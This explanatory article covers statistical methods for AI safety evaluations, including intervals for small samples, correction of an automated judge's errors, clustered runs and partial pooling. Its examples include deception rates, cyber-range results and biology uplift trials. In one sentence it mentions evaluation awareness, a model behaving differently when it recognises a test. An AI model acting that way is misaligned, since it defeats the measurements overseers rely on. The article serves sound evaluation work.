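# Evaluating AI safety when reliable measurements are few, noisy or unrepresentative

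## What a safety evaluation estimates and what it is checked against

A safety evaluation measures how an AI model behaves in situations where it could do harm, such as whether it deceives users, sabotages code, or helps a novice build a weapon. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations, and the results influence whether a company releases a model, restricts it or chooses it over another. Evaluators usually run the model on a set of test cases, have people or software grade each output, and report the share of bad ones.

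That share is an estimate, and how far to trust it is a statistical question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that AI researchers had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, found that they were still reporting scores without error bars. Safety evaluators face a harder problem than most, because the behaviour they look for is usually rare and verdicts reliable enough to base a decision on are usually expensive.

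### Models A and B

Suppose an evaluator must choose between two language models, A and B. Her estimand, the exact quantity she wants to learn, is the share of each model's deployment conversations in which it deceives the user. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a sociology methods article, argues that researchers should state the estimand precisely and outside any statistical model, which in practice means before choosing a formula. "How deceptive is model A?" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify which users, which tasks, or what counts as deception.

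The true rates, or base rates, are 2% for A and 3% for B, but the evaluator does not know this. She has a random sample of 10,000 deployment transcripts from each model. A judge, which is an automated grader and usually a language model, has labelled all of them, and human experts have labelled a random 100 from each sample. An expert's verdict on one transcript is a trusted label, the best she can get. Together, the expert labels are her reference measurement, which she treats as the truth when she checks the models or the judge. Many papers call it "ground truth".

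The experts find deception in 2 of A's 100 transcripts and 3 of B's, so her estimates are 2% and 3%. She was lucky, because about 13% of the time 100 transcripts from A would contain no deception. The standard error measures the effect of this luck as the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average. For a share p among n independent cases, it equals √(p(1−p)/n). For A that is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4 percentage points on an estimate of 2%. Bias is the distance between that long-run average and the truth, and taking more measurements in the same way does not reduce it.

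From the same labels she can compute a 95% confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from binomial probabilities, gives 0.2% to 7.0% for A and 0.6% to 8.5% for B. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey et al., 2015) defines a confidence interval as the output of a procedure whose intervals contain the true value a fixed share of the time over repeated sampling. That share, here 95%, is called the coverage. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that A's true rate lies between 0.2% and 7.0%. The paper shows why with a procedure that takes two observations and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage is 50%, but anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains the true value.

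A probability statement about the rate itself requires a credible interval, which depends on a prior distribution. The prior states what the evaluator believed about the rate before the data came in. If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 2 bad transcripts in 100 give a 95% credible interval of 0.6% to 7.0%, close to the confidence interval. The two intervals can differ considerably when there are few data and the prior strongly favors some rates over others.

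### Why trusted labels are scarce

The most obvious reason is that expert time is expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label model outputs, with some tasks taking several hours. At $500 an hour and one hour per transcript, the evaluator's 200 expert labels would cost $100,000, and labeling all 20,000 transcripts this way would cost $10 million.

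Human reference data is harder to collect for tasks in which a model works with tools for hours, because the human comparison takes hours too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses over 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, from which the research group METR established how long each task takes a skilled person. Longer tasks had less reference data. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human researchers at designing experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Its reference for each task is the best human attempt, sometimes out of only two. A reference based on two attempts is unreliable, because a third could raise it but not lower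 it.

Other questions need trials on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with dangerous biology by putting 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Of the 77 with access to language models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks; of the 76 with only the ordinary internet, 5 did. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. A Bayesian model that pooled evidence across all five laboratory tasks gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same core sequence, with a credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which changed the estimated effect from a decrease in success to an increase. Confidence in the second estimate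 depends on accepting the Bayesian model's assumptions about how success at one task relates to success at another.

Recruitment for such trials is slow as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams across the four domains. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that somebody also has to watch the participants while they work, both for the data and for safety.

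Evaluators cannot allow some harms to happen even once, so they have to measure a substitute. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, novices worked through tasks that model the procedure for building a dangerous pathogen, but with a common laboratory virus. Evaluators therefore have no trusted label for the dangerous version, and adding participants would not establish how well the substitute matches it.

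### Few labels, wrong labels, unrepresentative cases

A reference measurement can let an evaluator down in three ways, and the example can show each of them.

A rate estimated from few labels is imprecise. With 100 expert labels, A's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%. Collecting more labels narrows this range, but expert labels are expensive, and quadrupling their number only halves the standard error. Increasing the number from 100 to 10,000 would reduce A's standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.14.

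Wrong labels distort the rate. Suppose the judge flags 80% of truly deceptive transcripts (its sensitivity) and 5% of acceptable ones (its false-positive rate). It will then flag 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5% of A's transcripts and 7.25% of B's. Most of the flags are false alarms because acceptable transcripts are far more common.

| Model | True rate | Experts, 100 labels | 95% interval | Judge, 10,000 labels | 95% interval |
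|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2 bad | 0.2% to 7.0% | 650 flagged | 6.0% to 7.0% |
| B | 3% | 3 bad | 0.6% to 8.5% | 725 flagged | 6.7% to 7.8% |

The judge's intervals are narrow, and both are far from the true values. She also can't assume that judges always err in this direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), on attacks against audio models, the judge flagged 43 safe outputs and missed 3 unsafe ones among 500. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge made 14 mistakes on 200 responses, and 13 of them were failures to flag harm. Experts make mistakes too. If her experts miss a quarter of all deceptions, their estimate of A's rate will average 1.5%, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

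If the test cases are unrepresentative, an evaluation can estimate the wrong quantity even when every label is correct. Suppose A deceives users in 0.5% of ordinary chats and 8% of long agent tasks, while B deceives them in 3% of both. If agent tasks make up a fifth of deployment, the true rates are 2% for A and 3% for B. An evaluator who has no deployment transcripts might build a test set that is half chats and half agent tasks. A would then deceive in 4.25% of cases and B in 3%, so B would wrongly look safer. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out more generally that one set of runs can support several estimands, and that a ranking on one is not a ranking on the others. Even when the mix of tasks is right, a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently for that reason.

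More data of the same kind helps only with the shortage of labels. If the judge graded a million of A's transcripts, the interval would narrow to between 6.45% and 6.55% but would still be centered on the same wrong number. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in simulations. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same.

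### Where the randomness comes from

The evaluator could have drawn different cases, the model could have sampled a different answer to each, and the grader could have given each answer a different verdict.

Miller's formula for the variance of an average score over n independent cases, (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, separates the variation between cases from the variation between repeated answers to the same case. Here x is the model's average score on a case, and σ² is the variance of its answers to that case. When the score records misbehaviour, x is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour. Suppose every prompt has a 2% chance of making A deceive, or instead that 2% of prompts make it deceive every time and the rest never do. Running each of 100 prompts once gives a standard error of 1.4 points in both situations. Running each prompt 100 times lowers it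 to 0.14 points in the first situation, because all 10,000 answers are independent. In the second, the standard error stays at 1.4 points because the extra runs only repeat the same 100 outcomes.

The effective sample size is the number of independent trusted labels that would give the same precision as the data at hand. If experts graded all 10,000 answers, it would be 10,000 in the first world and 100 in the second. It also shrinks when cases are related. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for questions sharing a passage, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

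Real models fall between the extremes. In Miller's illustration, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and sampling more can cut it by at most two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models question by question across many benchmarks and found that answer sampling typically contributed more noise than the choice of questions. Those benchmarks mostly tested ability, though, and for a rare failure that a few odd prompts trigger reliably, more of the noise would come from the choice of questions.

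Repeated calls to the same judge can produce different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores to this inconsistency on the same question. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, sampling new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the same ones. The benchmark used an ensemble of judges, which may explain part of the gap. Its developers expect the ratio to change with the size of the ensemble and the detail of the rubric.

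Averaging over many transcripts removes most of that variation, but it does not remove the effect of the choice of judge. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, Messing traced 43.8% of the variance in the overall score to which of three judges did the grading, and under 0.5% to repeated calls. A judge's leaning is a bias for an evaluator who has settled on that judge, and counts as randomness only when she asks what another reasonable judge would have told her. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that when judges differ in which models they favour, adding test items cannot raise a single judge's reliability above a certain ceiling. The ceiling depends on the set-up. On one chat benchmark it was 0.60 (1 would be perfect) with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, about 0.80 with six current judges, and 0.986 in a separate design where judges compared two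 answers side by side.

### The test set and the wider population

An evaluator may want to know how a model performs on the specific cases in a test, or on all the cases from which the test is a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

The choice of cases adds no uncertainty to an estimate for the fixed set. In the scenario where 2% of prompts always trigger deception, the evaluator can learn A's exact rate on her 100 prompts from one correctly graded run, but the standard error for the population of prompts is still 1.4 points. Wang gives a similar example with no randomness in the answers, in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. B is better on this test, but either score could easily shift by 5 on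 another 100 questions of the same kind, so we can't tell whether B is better at such questions in general.

The fixed set is sometimes the right target, for instance when a developer has promised to block a published list of attacks, but usually the target should be wider because users do not confine themselves to the test prompts. A wider target adds uncertainty to the estimate. In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time) at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 that allows for a different draw of tasks as well as different runs. The population of tasks also has to stay the same for estimates to be comparable. METR's revised task collection raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and METR acknowledged that the new tasks had slightly changed what it was estimating.

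### Estimating a rate, bounding it, ordering two models

Suppose the evaluator needs A's actual rate, perhaps to estimate how many users it will deceive in a month. Overestimating and underestimating the rate are both problems for her, so she needs either many trusted labels or labels that are easier to get but less reliable, along with a way to correct them.

If she only has to show that the rate is below a limit, she needs only the upper end of the interval. With 2 bad transcripts in 100, the one-sided 95% upper bound for A is about 6.2%, which meets a limit of 7% but not one of 5%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Likewise, a lack of convincing evidence that A exceeds 5% does not show that it is below 5%. Overcounting is tolerable for this purpose,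 so figures from a judge that raises too many alarms but rarely misses a harm, like the one in *SARSteer*, can still serve as upper bounds.

One hundred expert labels per model are too few to order A and B reliably. The true gap is 1 point, and the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. The experts would find more deception in A than in B about 24% of the time, and equal numbers another 17%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, she would need roughly 3,800 expert labels per model. Published rankings can have the same problem. In a public comparison of several models that *evalci*'s developers re-analysed, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

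However, an error that affects both models equally need not change their order. The judge's rates of 6.5% and 7.25% are both far too high, but A still comes out ahead. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If its false-positive rate were 6% on A's transcripts and 5% on B's, it would flag 7.5% of A's and 7.25% of B's, and a comparison based on 20,000 labels would rank B ahead even though it is the worse model.

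## Uncertainty from a handful of runs

The intervals given earlier for A and B came from the Clopper–Pearson method. Most evaluators who report an interval use a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The approximation is poor when there are few results.

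If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points, so the textbook interval runs from about 2% to 58%. The lower end is not credible, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in at least 3 of 10 runs. If the model succeeds in 0 of 10 runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, even though ten runs cannot rule out success.

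Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval also extends below zero whenever the observed rate is under 1/(1 + n/1.96²). That threshold is 28% for 10 runs and 3.7% for 100, so the evaluator's 2 bad transcripts in 100 for model A give an interval of −0.7% to 4.7%. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* reports a 95% interval of −13% to 65% for a success rate, which cannot be negative.

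### Intervals that suit small samples

The textbook formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is itself unreliable when there are few runs. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true rate. A candidate θ is in the interval if the observed rate p is within 1.96 of those standard errors, that is, if |p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For 3 in 10, the interval runs from 11% to 60%.

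The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would.

A Bayesian who initially treats all rates as equally likely, and then sees s successes and f failures, gets a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution for the true rate. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of one third and puts 95% of its probability between 11% and 61%.

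| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 3 in 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 6 in 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
| 2 in 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues measured the coverage of these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets from each at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Direct calculation for the same set-up gives about 87% at 30 items, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. With three items, the four possible scores are equally likely, and for two of them (none right and all right) the interval has no width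 and misses the true rate.

In the simulations, the coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% even with few items, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The bootstrap, which draws new data sets at random from the original and measures how much their average varies, did badly. If all ten runs failed, every resampled set also consists of ten failures, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

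The simulations somewhat favoured the Beta interval because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, and found that the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the textbook intervals did.

An average over all rates can also hide poor coverage at the low rates that matter most for safety. When the true rate is 2%, as it is for A, the textbook interval from 100 labels contains it about 87% of the time, because the interval misses whenever the experts find nothing. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta over Clopper–Pearson because their intervals are narrower. But of the three, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, so an evaluator who has to defend an upper limit may reasonably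 accept the extra width.

### Two checkpoints on one cyber range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks called ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

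The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10, which is not clear evidence of progress. The Wilson intervals, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this split would be if the two checkpoints were equally good. If we divide the 20 runs, 9 of them successes, at random into two groups of ten, the successes split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time, so p is about 0.37. The later checkpoint would have needed at least 9 successes for p to fall below 0.05.

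A Bayesian analysis of the same 20 runs, with a separate uniform prior for each checkpoint's success rate, gives a probability of about 90% that the later checkpoint has the higher rate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +60 points. This result sounds more favourable but is compatible with the earlier one, because it still leaves about a one in ten chance that the later checkpoint is no better. The separate priors are also questionable, because two versions of one model probably have similar success rates. A prior that reflected this would bring the probability closer to 50%.

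One success is enough for decisions that depend only on whether the model can complete the attack at all. The small sample is a problem only for claims about how often the model succeeds or how much it has improved.

AISI also reports the average number of steps a model completes, which was 22 of 32 for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts use more of the information in each run than a pass or fail result does, but 10 runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent results, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. On AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking those systems.

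The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. More attempts on either range would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate on that range, but not of how much success rates vary between ranges, and AISI has only these two. The two success rates, 60% and 30%, average 45%, with a standard error of 15 points based on their spread. Because two values give a poor estimate of spread, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval comes from Student's t distribution and is 12.7 instead of 1.96. The resulting interval is 45% plus or minus 191 points, which covers every possible success rate.

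### When runs share a task

Ranges are one example of clustering, where results come in groups and results within a group tend to be alike. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), a paper on machine learning agents, gives a formula for the variance of an average over data with three levels. Applied to an evaluation with m families of tasks, K tasks in each family and N runs of each task, it is

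σ²(family)/m + σ²(task)/(mK) + σ²(run)/(mKN).

Each σ² is the variance that one level contributes. The number of runs N appears only in the last term, so extra runs cannot reduce the first two.

Suppose an evaluator has 5 families of 4 tasks and runs each task 10 times, for 200 runs in total. The variance is 0.04 between families, 0.06 between tasks in a family and 0.10 between runs of a task. If she treats the runs as independent, she divides the total variance, 0.20, by 200 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The correct variance is 0.04/5 + 0.06/20 + 0.10/200 = 0.0115, which gives a standard error of 10.7 points. Her 200 runs are therefore about as precise as 17 independent ones. Running every task 100 times would lower the standard error only to 10.5 points. Spreading the original 200 runs over 10 families of 4 tasks, with 5 runs per task,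 would lower it to 7.7 points.

In practice, the evaluator does not know these variances and has to estimate the uncertainty from the data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software, proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for this. Each repetition resamples the scenarios within each app, then the configurations within each scenario, then the individual runs, and then recomputes the score. The paper argues that resampling only the runs would greatly understate the uncertainty. AISI uses a similar method for its shorter cyber tasks, resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times.

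This works only if there are enough groups to resample. With AISI's two ranges, each resample would contain either one range twice or both ranges, so the average could only be 30%, 45% or 60%, apart from noise between runs. Miller's standard error for clustered questions, which adds a term for results that vary together, has the same weakness. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it missed their target coverage when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the target at every sample size, though the simulated data came from that same model.

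### Partial pooling

Suppose an evaluator has ten cyber ranges and does ten runs on each. If she analysed each range separately, the interval for the success rate on a range with 3 successes would be 11% to 61%. Combining all 100 runs would give a narrow interval, but only by assuming that the ranges are equally hard. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses the data to estimate how much the ranges differ, then pulls each range's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the ranges appear to differ less.

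The arithmetic is simplest if the success rates of different ranges follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. The estimate for a range with s successes in n runs is then (a + s)/(a + b + n), as if the other ranges had contributed a + b extra runs with a successes among them. If ranges differ a lot, the distribution might be Beta(2, 2), and the estimate for a range with 3 successes in 10 runs is 5/14, or 36%. If they are more alike, it might be Beta(10, 10), and the estimate is 13/30, or 43%, with an interval of 26% to 61%. The other ranges affect the estimate less when a range has more runs of its own, so with 30 successes in 100 runs and Beta(2, 2) the estimate would be 31%.

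Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI for evaluations in which repeated runs are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and areas by model. They had in mind agent evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. HiBayES converts each success rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, as a bell curve requires. In its simplest version, the number of correct answers in area j follows a binomial distribution with success rate p_j, and the log-odds of the p_j follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The software estimates μ, σ and all the p_j together. More complex versions add a bell curve for each further level.

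In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%), with overall performance midway between the two. A plain average over all the questions is 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues call this an overestimate, which is right if the aim is to measure performance on a typical area. For performance on a typical question from this mix, 78% is the better estimate.

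The example also shows how much the prior can matter. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior for σ that favours values of about 0.1 or less. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is only 2.5 percentage points. Coding and reasoning differed by 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but ten would not have been. With σ at 0.1 and ten runs in an area near 50%, the area's own results would get a weight of about 2% in its estimate, and the average of the other areas would get the rest.

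Their third example is closer to a safety evaluation of agents. They tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about 10 runs per task and 11,650 runs in all. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model fits such data poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues also fitted a beta-binomial model, which lets each set of repeated runs have its own success rate. It scored better on a measure of how well a statistical model predicts new data. When repeated runs of a task usually give the same result, money is better spent on new tasks than on more repeats.

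*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared ordinary intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a bootstrap of whole clusters, and HiBayES, which uses a hierarchical model. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between models that did not exist. The cluster bootstrap respected the grouping, but its estimates on the agent benchmark varied considerably with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

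This is a limited point in favour of hierarchical models. An estimate that relies on a prior changes little when data are added or removed, even if the prior is wrong, so a stable estimate can still be inaccurate.

### Pooling across models

Keller and colleagues use a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Their study, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3 in February 2026, applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of the same kind as those in the test), the method's estimates were close to plain averages and its intervals were narrower.

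The usual interval treats the questions as a random sample. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and one about spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, their results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. An evaluator who can run a few more measurements would therefore do better to add questions to the table task, while repeated attempts would help relatively more on the fallacy task.

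The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. An evaluator who pools groups assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data she had no reason to expect any particular group to be higher or lower than the others. She usually also assumes that their log-odds follow a bell curve, in which extreme groups are very rare. In safety work, she often has good reason to expect one group to be worse, and that group may be the one she most needs to know about.

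In the earlier example, model A deceives users in 0.5% of chats and 8% of long agent tasks. Suppose experts label 25 agent transcripts and find 2 deceptions, which is 8%. If data from many kinds of chat have given the evaluator's model a prior centred near 0.5%, with the weight of 200 transcripts containing one deception, the pooled estimate for agent tasks is (1 + 2)/(200 + 25), or 1.3%. A full hierarchical model would estimate a wider spread between groups after including the agent tasks, and so would move their estimate less far toward the chat rate, but one unusual group among a few provides little evidence about the spread. The evaluator could instead give agent tasks their own average in the model. It is also sensible to report the unpooled 2 in 25 next to any pooled figure, so that readers can see how much pooling changed the estimate.

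### Time horizons when long tasks are few

METR's time horizons rely on a statistical model in a different way. METR runs each AI model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an AI model fails many of the long tasks, METR has data on both sides of that point. If it solves nearly all of them, the crossing point depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

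METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable with its current tasks. Tasks at the length that mattered were already scarce in METR's original data, where *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 between one and four hours, the range frontier models had reached in 2025. METR then enlarged the collection, but it was nearly saturated by the time of the *February 2026 progress report*.

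AISI faces the same limit with its shorter cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate a model's horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If we count tasks instead of runs, six successes out of six give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 54% to 100% for the share of such tasks that the model could solve, and repeating the same tasks does not narrow it. AISI caps the number of tokens a model may use per task, partly because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon.

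The trend over time is more certain than the latest points. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check tests whether the estimate depends on any one model, but it cannot reveal errors that come from the tasks, because every model faced the same ones.

Errors in the analysis can also go unnoticed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps the coefficients of a fitted curve small. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Such a penalty flattens the curve, and if a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve tends to cross 50% at longer task lengths. The January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude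 Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

For Mythos Preview, 20% is small compared with an interval whose upper end is more than six times its lower end. But this mistake raised the estimates for recent models together, which made progress look faster than it was, whereas sampling error raises some estimates and lowers others. Resampling tasks and runs could not have exposed the mistake, because every resample would have used the same faulty fit. A lead author on METR's original study wrote in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, although he still believes in the core results.

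### The novice biology trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues had far more participants than AISI had runs, but it still produced very little information about its main outcome. Only 4 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of those without. When two rates are small, the precision of their ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. Here the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/4 + 1/5), or 0.67, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of more than three in either direction.

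The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that language models really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would have had less than a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. It would have needed about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance.

So the lack of a significant difference was likely even if language models gave substantial help, and it is not evidence that they gave none. To show that the effect was negligible, the investigators would have had to say in advance how large an increase would matter and then obtain an interval entirely below it. If the limit were a 50% increase (a ratio of 1.5), the reported interval of 0.24 to 2.62 would fail the test. The trial is evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, for novices using the models of mid-2025.

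For a typical laboratory task, the trial's Bayesian model gave a ratio of 1.4 in favour of access to language models, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is another use of partial pooling, and it uses data that the main comparison leaves out. However, Hong and colleagues ran the analysis after seeing the results, and it estimates the effect on a typical task, whereas the trial set out to measure completion of the full sequence. A novice who gets better at several separate steps may still fail to complete all of them.

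## Errors in the reference labels

The intervals in the previous section account for a small sample but not for wrong labels. The judge that graded A's and B's transcripts misses some deceptions and flags some acceptable answers, so the evaluator has to correct its counts before estimating a rate from them. Experts and the people who write benchmark answer keys also make mistakes.

### Correcting a judge's count

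A flagged transcript is either a deception that the judge caught or an acceptable answer that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the base rate, then

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

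The evaluator's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 6.5% of A's transcripts and 7.25% of B's, so the corrected rates are (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%, for A and (7.25 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 3%, for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with a confidence interval. A fixed adjustment would not work, because the size and direction of the error depend on the base rate. This judge overstates any rate below 20% and understates any rate above it.

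The correction also increases the standard error. The flagged share for A has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and dividing by 0.75, the gap between the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, raises it to 0.33. If the gap were 0.25, the corrected standard error would be four times the uncorrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) credits Lang and Reiczigel (2014) with showing that the variance grows with the inverse square of this gap.

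A standard error of 0.33 points is still excellent, since it would take about 1,800 expert labels to match it. But it assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. If she estimates them from m₁ bad and m₀ acceptable transcripts that experts have labelled, the approximate variance for N judge labels is

[f(1 − f)/N + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (Se − FPR)²,

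where f is the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate. Her 100 expert labels for A include 2 bad transcripts and 98 acceptable ones, and the standard error comes to 3.0 points. The experts' own estimate, with no judge at all, has a standard error of 1.4.

Most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the false-positive rate. With 98 acceptable transcripts, its standard error is 2.2 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point excess of flags that the evaluator is trying to interpret. The correction also uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they show directly about A. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this correction with methods that use the labels for both purposes, including prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average by its average error on the expert-labelled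 cases.

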